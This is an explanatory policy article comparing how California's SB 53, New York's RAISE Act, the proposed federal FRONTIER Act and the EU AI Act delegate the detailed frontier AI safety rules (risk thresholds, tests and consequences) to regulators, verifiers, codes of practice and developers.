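# Who writes the detailed safety rules for frontier AI: delegation to regulators, standards bodies, private verifiers and company boards

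## What it means to delegate safety rules, and why AI frameworks do it

Frontier AI safety rules are requirements on the companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent harm on a very large scale, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Governments and companies have been writing them since about 2023, in statutes, codes of practice, voluntary accords and company policies. A founding text that sets such safety goals is a *charter*, whether or not it is law. Most charters state a goal for developers, such as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and leave someone else to work out what it requires in practice.

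*Delegation* means giving another body the power to decide what a general requirement means in detail. That detail is called the *specification*, and much of it is still missing for frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists four common elements: a written safety framework that the developer keeps up to date, publication of that framework (often with redactions), assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. These are all activities, and a developer could carry them out without knowing how much risk is too much.

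Company proposals have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's governance blueprint, argues that the blueprint lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. For instance, a duty to run severe-risk evaluations is hard to meet until someone has designed the evaluations and decided how to interpret the results.

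### The four parts of a safety requirement

A full specification has four parts: the harm that the requirement covers, the level of risk that is too high, the test that shows whether a model has reached that level, and the consequence, meaning what the developer must then do. A motorway speed limit has all four. The harm is a crash, the level is 70 miles per hour, the test is a speed camera, and a driver over the limit must slow down. (The fine is a separate thing, a penalty for not slowing down.)

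Another example is a duty to prevent a model from giving material help with a biological weapon. A California working group on frontier AI wrote in 2025 that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks from novices had grown in the few months since its draft. Sen. Scott Wiener's office quoted that passage in support of his bill, which became the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and is now in force. The law's definition of catastrophic risk shows how much a legislature settles and how much it leaves open.

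The definition covers a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of the listed incidents is a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Information does not count if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

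California's wording is hard to apply to some cases. Suppose a model coaches a beginner through a published laboratory method, spotting mistakes and suggesting fixes. Every fact it uses can be found in a library, but the coaching can't, so it is unclear whether this is expert-level assistance or public information in a substantially similar form. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, drops the reference to experts and covers assistance "that is not publicly available". (The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).) Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a legal study of such definitions. California's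 test depends on how good the help is, the federal bill's on whether it is already public, and the executive order's on what it does for a beginner. The coaching clearly meets the executive order's test, but could be argued either way under the other two.

The California Legislature required only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The figure of 50 people sets the size of the harm but not its probability. The federal bill is more specific. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. One natural reading is that assessors should compare expected values, multiplying probability by magnitude on each side. Suppose two assessors consider an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000, their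 expected deaths per year are 10 and 0.01, a thousandfold difference, and the bill's definition provides no way to decide who is right. It also doesn't specify whether assessors should simply multiply or give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

The choice of test is even more open. A developer might give the model virology exam questions, ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without it. These tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail another. Results on the same test can also vary with who runs it, because better tools or prompts often reveal more of what the model can do.

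California requires large developers to publish their approach to applying mitigations and how they review whether those mitigations are adequate when deciding whether to deploy. The sections that set this out do not name any mitigation for a model that crosses a threshold or tell developers to withhold it. Somebody other than the legislature must therefore specify most of the rules, and the two texts divide that work differently.

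| Part of the requirement | California Legislature: SB 53, in force | U.S. House of Representatives: FRONTIER Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Legislature defines it; developers interpret it first | Congress defines it; developers interpret it first |
| Level that is too high | Developer defines its own capability thresholds | Congress supplies the benefit-against-risk balance; developer sets thresholds; licensed private verifiers judge the largest developers against the balance |
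| Test | Developer chooses | Developer chooses; verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, which a Commerce Department official must find adequate |
| Consequence | Developer chooses mitigations and decides on deployment | Developer decides on deployment; verifiers recommend corrective action |

### Principles and rules

Regulation can leave a requirement open by mistake or on purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the fullest treatment of doing so on purpose. It defines a rule as prescribing or prohibiting a specific behaviour, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and lets the regulated party work out how to meet it. For frontier AI, a rule might fix the protocol for a dangerous-capability test,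 while a principle might require that systems be "safe and secure".

Rules give companies certainty and are cheap to enforce, since an inspector only has to compare conduct with the text. But whoever drafts them must already know what good conduct looks like, and companies may obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Policymakers can write a principle before anyone knows the best way to satisfy it, and companies then have a reason to invent better methods. However, checking compliance with a principle takes case-by-case judgment, which costs more and gives officials room for bias.

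Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum and place each requirement on it separately, because one legal regime can sensibly contain both. A requirement can also move along the spectrum. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues are careful about this precedent because the US military developed nuclear technology first, so early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas in AI the companies know more.

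Three kinds of actor can supply detail in their scheme. Legislators pass statutes, regulators issue binding administrative rules under those statutes, and standards bodies write voluntary technical documents. Detail normally increases on the way down. To decide how far it should go, policymakers first set a ceiling on specificity by asking:

- how well anyone understands the risk;
- whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it;
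- how much legal certainty matters;
- how closely the companies' incentives match the public's.

They then decide who drafts the rules. The choice depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how difficult that is, whose incentives fit the goal, and whether the delegating body can oversee the drafter or take the power back.

The authors run nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper through these questions.

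| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail, per Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies (if a model can do X, apply safeguard Y) | Abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing the policies |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Companies |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Regulators, perhaps without standards bodies |
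| Security, including theft of model weights | Middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Regulators for the former; standards bodies and companies do more on the latter |
| Identifiers of AI-generated content | Rather specific | Standards bodies, adapting existing standards and drawing on companies' expertise |
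| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government institutes outline priorities; companies, academics and civil society choose methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set objectives, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and leave the methods open |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies may recommend practices |

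The biological-weapon duty depends mostly on capability scaling, evaluations and misuse prevention, which are at the abstract end of the table. The practices that the paper would specify in detail today are mostly about disclosure. These placements are judgment calls, and the paper acknowledges substantial uncertainty about them and calls its framework a coarse tool.

Overall, they recommend requiring developers to follow high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how they do it, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. A charter that has the principles but lacks the oversight therefore doesn't follow this advice. Close oversight could mean that developers submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deployment, or even that officials are stationed permanently in developers' offices. The regime should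 become more rule-based as good practice settles.

The argument rests on seven stated assumptions: (1) risks are poorly understood and changing, (2) safety practices are immature, (3) developers are best placed to improve those practices, (4) developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, (5) regulators lack expertise and information, (6) regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and (7) a handful of rich companies can cope with legal uncertainty. The paper accepts that if some of these assumptions are wrong, a more rules-heavy approach might be better. It also concedes that misaligned incentives can undermine either approach, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule.

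The weakest of the seven is probably the claim that assessing is easier than specifying. An official can recognise a sloppy evaluation without being able to design a good one, so the claim is convincing for tests. It is much less convincing for the acceptable level of risk. To judge whether a safety case shows a model to be safe enough, the assessor needs a view on how safe is enough, and a bare principle doesn't provide one.

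### The possible delegates

Schuett and colleagues' three levels cover only some of those who write safety rules. A public regulator is a government agency that turns a statute into binding rules. In the United States, it usually does this through notice-and-comment rule-making, in which it publishes a draft and answers public comments before the rule takes effect. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that sets out their duties in more detail, and the European Commission can amend some details of the law. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization bring interested parties together to agree on technical documents, which are voluntary unless a law gives them some effect. The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess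 a developer's safety practices. Developers themselves write frontier AI frameworks, which are protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and some laws then oblige them to publish and follow these frameworks. Inside a developer, the board or a safety committee may make the final decision on what the framework contains and when it changes.

### The case for delegating, and the costs

The usual reason for delegating safety rules is expertise. Legislators deal with many subjects, and few of them or their staff can judge a virology evaluation. Agencies can build up specialist staff, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, and they can put more rules into effect, in more detail, than Congress can. Supporters of private verification make the same argument for experts outside government. The Foundation for American Innovation, which backs the FRONTIER Act,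 says the bill draws on the expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives of the industry's specialists.

Governments also delegate because they lack information, a problem that is harder to fix with money. A government can hire good evaluators, but without access to a company's unreleased model, they won't have the company's inside knowledge of which techniques get the most out of it.

Delegation can also let rules be updated faster. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update the computing-power threshold that decided which models it covered. But the bill also excluded any model that cost $100 million or less to train, and only another statute could have changed that figure. As computing gets cheaper, more powerful models would have fallen below the cutoff. Delegation doesn't guarantee speed, because standards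 bodies that work by consensus can be slow, and an agency has to write its first rules before it can update them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, describes the rule-making power as "narrow" and says the bill would give a new official 180 days to produce three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks.

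Delegation also has three drawbacks. *Capture* happens when the body that writes the rules comes to serve the companies that must follow them. Relying on companies for knowledge, as in the information argument, makes capture more likely, because the body also tends to adopt their view of what is reasonable. Schuett and colleagues single out the case where industry dominates a standards body, the body's process is opaque, and nobody can reverse the delegation.

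*Drift* is the gradual separation of a detailed rule from its goal. Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk it poses. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that layered proxies like these can easily stop serving their purpose. Goodhart's law describes one way this happens: a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If a biological-weapon rule depended only on a score on a fixed set of questions, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions, and the model could still coach someone through making a weapon.

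The last drawback of delegation is weaker democratic control. Passing a statute takes time and resources, but it gives rules public legitimacy and better protection against legal challenge. A common compromise is for the legislature to set a broad definition and for an agency to maintain a more technical one under it. Executive Order 14110 roughly followed this pattern. It described dangerous models broadly, directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and set a computing threshold that would apply until the department did so.

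These reasons and drawbacks apply unevenly to the four parts of a requirement. Expertise, information and speed are strong reasons to delegate the test, which is technical and goes out of date quickly, but much weaker reasons to delegate the level of risk. How many expected deaths a society should accept in exchange for faster drug discovery is partly a question of values, and a virologist has no special standing to answer it. Yet the California statute leaves the level almost entirely to developers, through the thresholds they define. The federal bill at least states a balance between risk and benefit, though the people applying it would still have to decide what a benefit is worth.

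### Accountability and legitimacy

Letting a delegate choose the level of risk would be easier to accept if the delegate had to answer for its choice. A rule-writer is *accountable* when it must explain its decisions to someone, answer that person's questions, and face consequences if the answers are poor. Publishing a framework provides the explanation, but does not by itself require the company to answer questions or face consequences for a bad threshold.

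A rule-writer is *legitimate* when it has a good claim to be obeyed. That claim may come from an election, a fair and open procedure, recognised competence, or the consent of those the rules bind. A rule-writer can be accountable without being legitimate. A company board, for example, is accountable to shareholders, who can replace it, but that gives it little claim to decide how much epidemic risk everyone else should bear. An elected legislature does have a good claim to decide this, but so far legislatures have mostly declined to do so.

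When policymakers write detailed rules, they are responsible for making sure that compliance achieves the goal. Schuett and colleagues note that principles shift part of this responsibility to the companies and can leave accountability gaps. Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold too high and follows its own framework, and a terrorist group then uses the model to make a weapon. Both the legislature and the developer could deny responsibility, the first because it required thresholds and the second because it kept to them.

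## Rules written by a public regulator

Legislatures often give a public regulator the power to fill in the details of a law. The agency's head answers to elected officials, and courts can strike down rules that go beyond the statute, so someone is accountable if a threshold is badly chosen. California's law gives its overseeing agency no broad rulemaking power, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York has given an agency that power, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require an agency to write rules.

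### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gov. Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with lawmakers and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

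The rewrite brought the text closer to California's law but did little to make it specific about risk. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final version, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework, but the legislature left the same parts of that duty unspecified as California's did.

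However, it created an office that could fill some of them. The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS). DWT's lawyers expect that DFS, which has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, may try to take a similar lead on AI.

### How far DIGIT's power goes

Section 1429 of the act authorises the office "to adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency", such as requirements for information after a critical safety incident, for sharing plans and protocols, and for sending frameworks to the office. The power is broad, as DWT describes it, but the examples in the section all concern information.

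Suppose DIGIT wanted to set a biological-weapon threshold for the whole industry. Its rule might classify a model as dangerous if the model doubles beginners' success rate on a harmless laboratory task. DIGIT could argue that the act requires thresholds and that its rule only implements that requirement. A developer could answer that the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the legislature left the choice of thresholds to companies and an agency can't take it back. The developer probably has the better argument, because the legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency".

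The penalties point the same way. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only when a large developer does one of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document that complies with the act;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

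DIGIT would struggle to punish a company for ignoring a rule that a model must pass a particular test before release, because such a rule doesn't fit this list as easily as a rule about documents does.

DIGIT could still achieve a lot by specifying what developers' documents must contain. It could require every framework to state, for biological weapons, the test the developer uses and the numerical result that would count as crossing the threshold. The developer would choose the number, and could choose a very high one, but would have to publish it and keep to it, since breaking its own framework is a violation. This would make vague frameworks much harder to write, and the state would not have to choose a level of risk.

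Hochul has also said that the state could require stronger safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would govern how developers build and run their systems, so it would probably need a new statute.

The act also gives DIGIT several smaller powers. It decides the form of the statement that large developers must file before they operate in New York. It can issue regulations that let developers follow a federal incident-reporting regime instead of New York's if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter. Large developers must send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but DIGIT can accept another reasonable schedule that a developer proposes. DWT's lawyers suggest that clients consider asking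 for a less frequent one. The act doesn't require DIGIT to publish such an agreement, so part of a developer's duty could be settled in private.

DIGIT has no stated power to decide who the law covers. The legislature set the computing and revenue thresholds in the statute, and DIGIT can only recommend changes to them, in a report it must send to the governor and legislative leaders each year from 2028.

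### What DIGIT has issued so far

A rule binds companies as a statute does, and a New York agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before adopting one. An agency can also issue guidance, which explains how it reads the law and what it expects of companies. Guidance is quicker to issue than a rule but creates no new legal duty by itself.

So far, DIGIT's known output is guidance and forms. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Its website also explains the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents: the developer has 72 hours from deciding that one has happened, or from learning facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe so. That explanation repeats the statute. (California allows 15 days.)

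The act requires a risk summary every three months but sets no filing date. In its guidance, DFS asks developers to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A compliance guide that National Law Review published in late 2026 describes this deadline as guidance and cites no adopted regulation under the act. A developer that filed every three months but missed the deadline could therefore argue that it had obeyed the law.

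None of this guidance specifies how much risk is too much, how to test for it or what to do if a model fails. One reason may be that the office is very new. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, on 21 September 2026. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA, says more full-time staff were due in the following weeks and months, to join DFS employees already working on the law. *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from Finance.ua, says Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software, and puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. Large developers must also pay shares of the running costs.

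Outside technical expertise could make up for some of DIGIT's inexperience. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. But the act gives DIGIT no power to approve or reject a framework, so a critical review would matter mainly if it showed non-compliance or embarrassed the company into changing the framework.

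State lawmakers have proposed adding requirements themselves. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's certification of a company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, and the maximum fines would apply per day. DIGIT might have been able to require some of the extra reporting by regulation, but the wider coverage and daily fines need a statute.

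### What the FRONTIER Act would order a regulator to write

New York's office may write rules when it sees a need. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act, House bill H.R. 9925, would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write rules on a list of subjects. All of those rules would go through notice and comment.

| Subject of the rules | Must the Under Secretary act? | First deadline | Later review |
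|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for developers' frameworks | Yes | 180 days after enactment | At least yearly |
| Licensing and oversight of private verifiers | Yes | 180 days | No interval set |
| What counts as a substantial change to a model or a material change to a framework | Yes | 180 days | No interval set |
| Formats for reports, redaction procedures and arrangements for state attorneys general to receive reports | No | None | No interval set |
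| Higher coverage thresholds | No | None | At least every two years |

Under the federal bill, the rules on changes would give developers common criteria for deciding when a change is big enough to require new disclosure, instead of letting each developer set its own. A substantial change to a model triggers a new public report on it, and a material change to a framework requires the developer to publish a justification. In New York, each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so two companies could make the same upgrade and reach different answers.

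The minimum requirements for frameworks matter most for safety, and the bill is vague about them. The U.S. House of Representatives' text says they must address each item that a framework has to contain, including how the developer identifies its risk thresholds, assesses models against them and decides whether to deploy. An Under Secretary could satisfy this with a template that, for example, requires each framework to have a section on thresholds. A more ambitious one could set a minimum safety standard, such as requiring every framework to include a trial that measures how much a model helps beginners with biological weapons tasks, and to treat a specified result as too dangerous for release.

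Both readings of "minimum requirements" are plausible. The bill's sponsors call the rule-making power narrow, which favours the template reading. But the list covers the substance of risk management, and a minimum that any document could meet would be pointless. The bill also gives the Under Secretary no target level of risk for these rules. It includes a test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but that test applies to the private verifiers' assessments of the very largest developers, and section 3 does not tie the framework rules to it.

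The bill may also have a drafting problem. In its summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". But section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework, lists the required contents without mentioning those requirements, and section 4's civil penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to a developer that "violates this section". A court would probably read the two sections together, since requirements that nobody had to follow would make no sense. A company facing a large fine could still argue otherwise, and Congress could remove that argument by adding one sentence.

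The deadlines could also cause trouble. Large developers would have to publish their first frameworks within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. If the Under Secretary finished the rules on day 180, existing large developers would have about six months to adapt. If the rules were late, the companies' deadline would still apply, so they would publish before the minimum requirements existed. The Under Secretary might then be tempted to base those requirements on what companies had already written.

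### Coverage thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's coverage thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The lowest tier covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

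There are good reasons to raise these figures over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, including some training models well behind the frontier. Inflation also pushes companies over a fixed dollar figure without making their models more dangerous. Higher thresholds would exempt these companies from duties that were not meant for them.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a model that can coach a beginner through making a biological weapon takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. Training an equally dangerous model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations after one year and 4.4 × 10²⁵ after two, falling below the threshold after about 15 months. The rate is hypothetical, but any steady improvement would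 eventually bring such a model below the threshold.

The spending thresholds can fail in the same way. A company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations while spending $200 million over three years would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but would not need a framework or an annual audit.

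The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Following that instruction would sometimes mean lowering a threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to do. The review every two years only has to determine whether an increase is warranted. If an increase turned out to be a mistake, the Under Secretary could try to restore the original figure by repealing the regulation, but an opponent might call that a forbidden reduction.

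The best defence of the one-way power is that an agency shouldn't be able to bring new companies under its control without a vote in Congress. A startup could then rely on the figures in the statute when planning its business. But if small models became dangerous quickly, the rules wouldn't cover them until Congress passed another law. A compromise would let the Under Secretary lower a threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing unless Congress confirmed it.

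### Who would run the federal office

Critics mainly object that the bill barely creates the office that would carry out its rule-making plan. Its list of definitions describes the Under Secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary" of Commerce, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. None of the nine sections that Trahan's office summarises sets up a staff or provides a budget, and the fees that the Under Secretary could collect from large developers would cover only the cost of the registration system. Critics also point to an earlier draft, which gave most of these duties to the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department body, and authorised $100 million a year for three years.

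Supporters could reply that Congress usually provides money in separate spending laws, that the Secretary could lend the office existing staff, and that committees can still add what is missing. These are reasonable answers about money but less convincing about time. New York already had a large financial regulator to house its office, yet 178 days passed between Hochul's signature on the final RAISE Act and the announcement of the first full-time hire. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days to appoint an Under Secretary, hire experts, publish three sets of proposed rules, read the comments and issue final versions. With so little time, the office would probably borrow heavily from frameworks that the companies have already written, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

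The bill is still a proposal, which two House committees received in July 2026. If it passed, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. Any regulation DIGIT adopted after the bill became law would appear to be a new obligation, so the state's rule-making power could lose most of its value before DIGIT had used it much.

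### Judging a law before its rules exist

One objection to all such laws is that legislators can't judge them when they vote, because the important content is written later. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, was an extreme case. Most of its duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left the criteria for these to later regulations, so Members of Parliament were voting on duties without knowing which systems they would cover. The bill would have required developers to assess and reduce risks, but it also left much of the detail about how to do this to regulations.

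The objection was right about coverage, because nobody could estimate the law's costs or benefits without knowing whether it applied to hiring software, medical tools or chatbots. In 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems, including those used in employment decisions, health care and policing. The government could evidently have put much of this in the original text. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills, so its failure doesn't prove that the objection caused it.

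The objection is weaker for technical detail. A legislator can't predict what an agency will decide about virology tests in three years, but can judge who will decide, what goal they must pursue, what procedure they must follow and how the legislature could reverse them. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do much better than AIDA on coverage because their thresholds are in the text. The FRONTIER Act also fixes a procedure and a timetable. But its framework rules could become either a template or a safety floor. Those would be very different laws, and a member of Congress voting on the bill would not know which one it would produce.

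South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, imposes safety duties on systems trained above a computing threshold, which it leaves to a presidential decree. The decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as New York's. The government can amend the decree without a new statute, so it can lower the threshold as well as raise it. This avoids the problem with the FRONTIER Act's one-way power, but it gives the government more freedom to decide who must comply.

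Korean legislators, like Canadian ones, voted without seeing a crucial number. But the Korean act did not take effect until January 2026, more than a year after the vote, and the decree setting the number was ready by then. Companies therefore knew whether the duties applied to them before the duties began. Congress could similarly make developers' first frameworks due a fixed time after the Under Secretary issues final rules. If the rules were late, the duty would be delayed too, and companies would not have to meet it without any minimum requirements.

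### Who fills the four parts

In both New York and the federal bill, the legislature defines the harm, and developers are the first to apply the definition to their models.

Developers still mostly decide how much risk is too much. In New York they set their own capability thresholds, and DIGIT can probably only require them to state those thresholds clearly. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set the balance of benefit against risk for the very largest developers. The Under Secretary could limit every large developer's choice of thresholds, but only if "minimum requirements" covers substance as well as form.

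In New York, developers choose the tests. The federal Under Secretary could require every framework to include certain kinds of test, and would also write minimum requirements for the private verifiers' assessments.

In New York, developers decide whether to add safeguards, delay a model or release it anyway, and DIGIT has no power to stop them. Developers would normally decide under the federal bill too, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

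## Codes and amendments under the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, leaves details to two kinds of delegate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can itself amend some of the Act's thresholds and lists. Most of the safety detail is in a code of practice that outside experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. A Commission department called the AI Office oversees the code and enforces the rules it is based on.

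The Act calls developers *providers*. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### What Parliament and the Council decided

Two bodies pass most EU laws: the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit. In Article 55 of the Act, they gave providers of models with *systemic risk* four safety duties:

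- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model adequately secure against cyberattack.

Roughly, a systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition clearly covers a biological attack, but it sets no numerical threshold like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable either.

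The legislators were more exact about which models the duties cover. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

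Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

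### What the Commission can change

The Commission can adopt two kinds of binding measure, *delegated acts*, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, and *implementing acts*, which set uniform conditions for carrying it out.

| Provision | What the Commission may change or set | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The computing threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators for classifying models | Delegated act |
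| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating further models | Delegated act |
| Article 53(5) | How providers measure and calculate certain figures in their technical documentation | Delegated act |
| Article 53(6) | The lists of information that providers must document | Delegated act |
| Article 56(9) | Common rules for carrying out providers' duties, if there is no adequate code | Implementing act |

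The four delegated powers concern which models the Act covers and what their providers document. None extends to the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission could therefore use a delegated act to halve the computing threshold, but not to prohibit the release of any model that doubles beginners' success on a laboratory task.

The European Commission's power over the threshold is wider than the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would let an official raise thresholds but not lower them. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In an online explanation, the Commission says it could adjust the figure or add further thresholds, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review".

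The lower European threshold also covers dangerous models for longer. In the earlier example of falling computing needs, a dangerous model dropped below the American threshold after about 15 months, but it would stay above the European one for about three years and four months. After that, the Commission could still designate it individually. However, a low threshold also catches more models that aren't dangerous, and their providers then have to argue for excluding them.

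### How Parliament and the Council keep control

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the conditions on delegated acts. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. The act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can block the act but can't rewrite it. A new threshold that the Commission adopted on 1 January might not apply until July.

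The powers over general-purpose models are also limited to five years from 1 August 2024, but they renew automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Nine months before the end, the Commission must report on how it has used the powers, so legislators should have about six months to decide whether to oppose renewal.

Either body can also revoke a power at any time, but existing delegated acts stay in force. If the Commission set the threshold far too high, revoking its power would stop it from making another mistake but also from correcting the first one, which would then require a new law. Objecting in the first few months is a much better remedy.

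The Commission can designate a single model faster because this requires only a decision, not a delegated act. This division is sensible because legislators scrutinize changes to the rule for a whole industry, but the Commission can act on an unexpectedly dangerous model without waiting six months for that scrutiny.

### Who wrote the code of practice

Recital 117, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, calls codes of practice a "central tool" for compliance. Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate them, and set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first.

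The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

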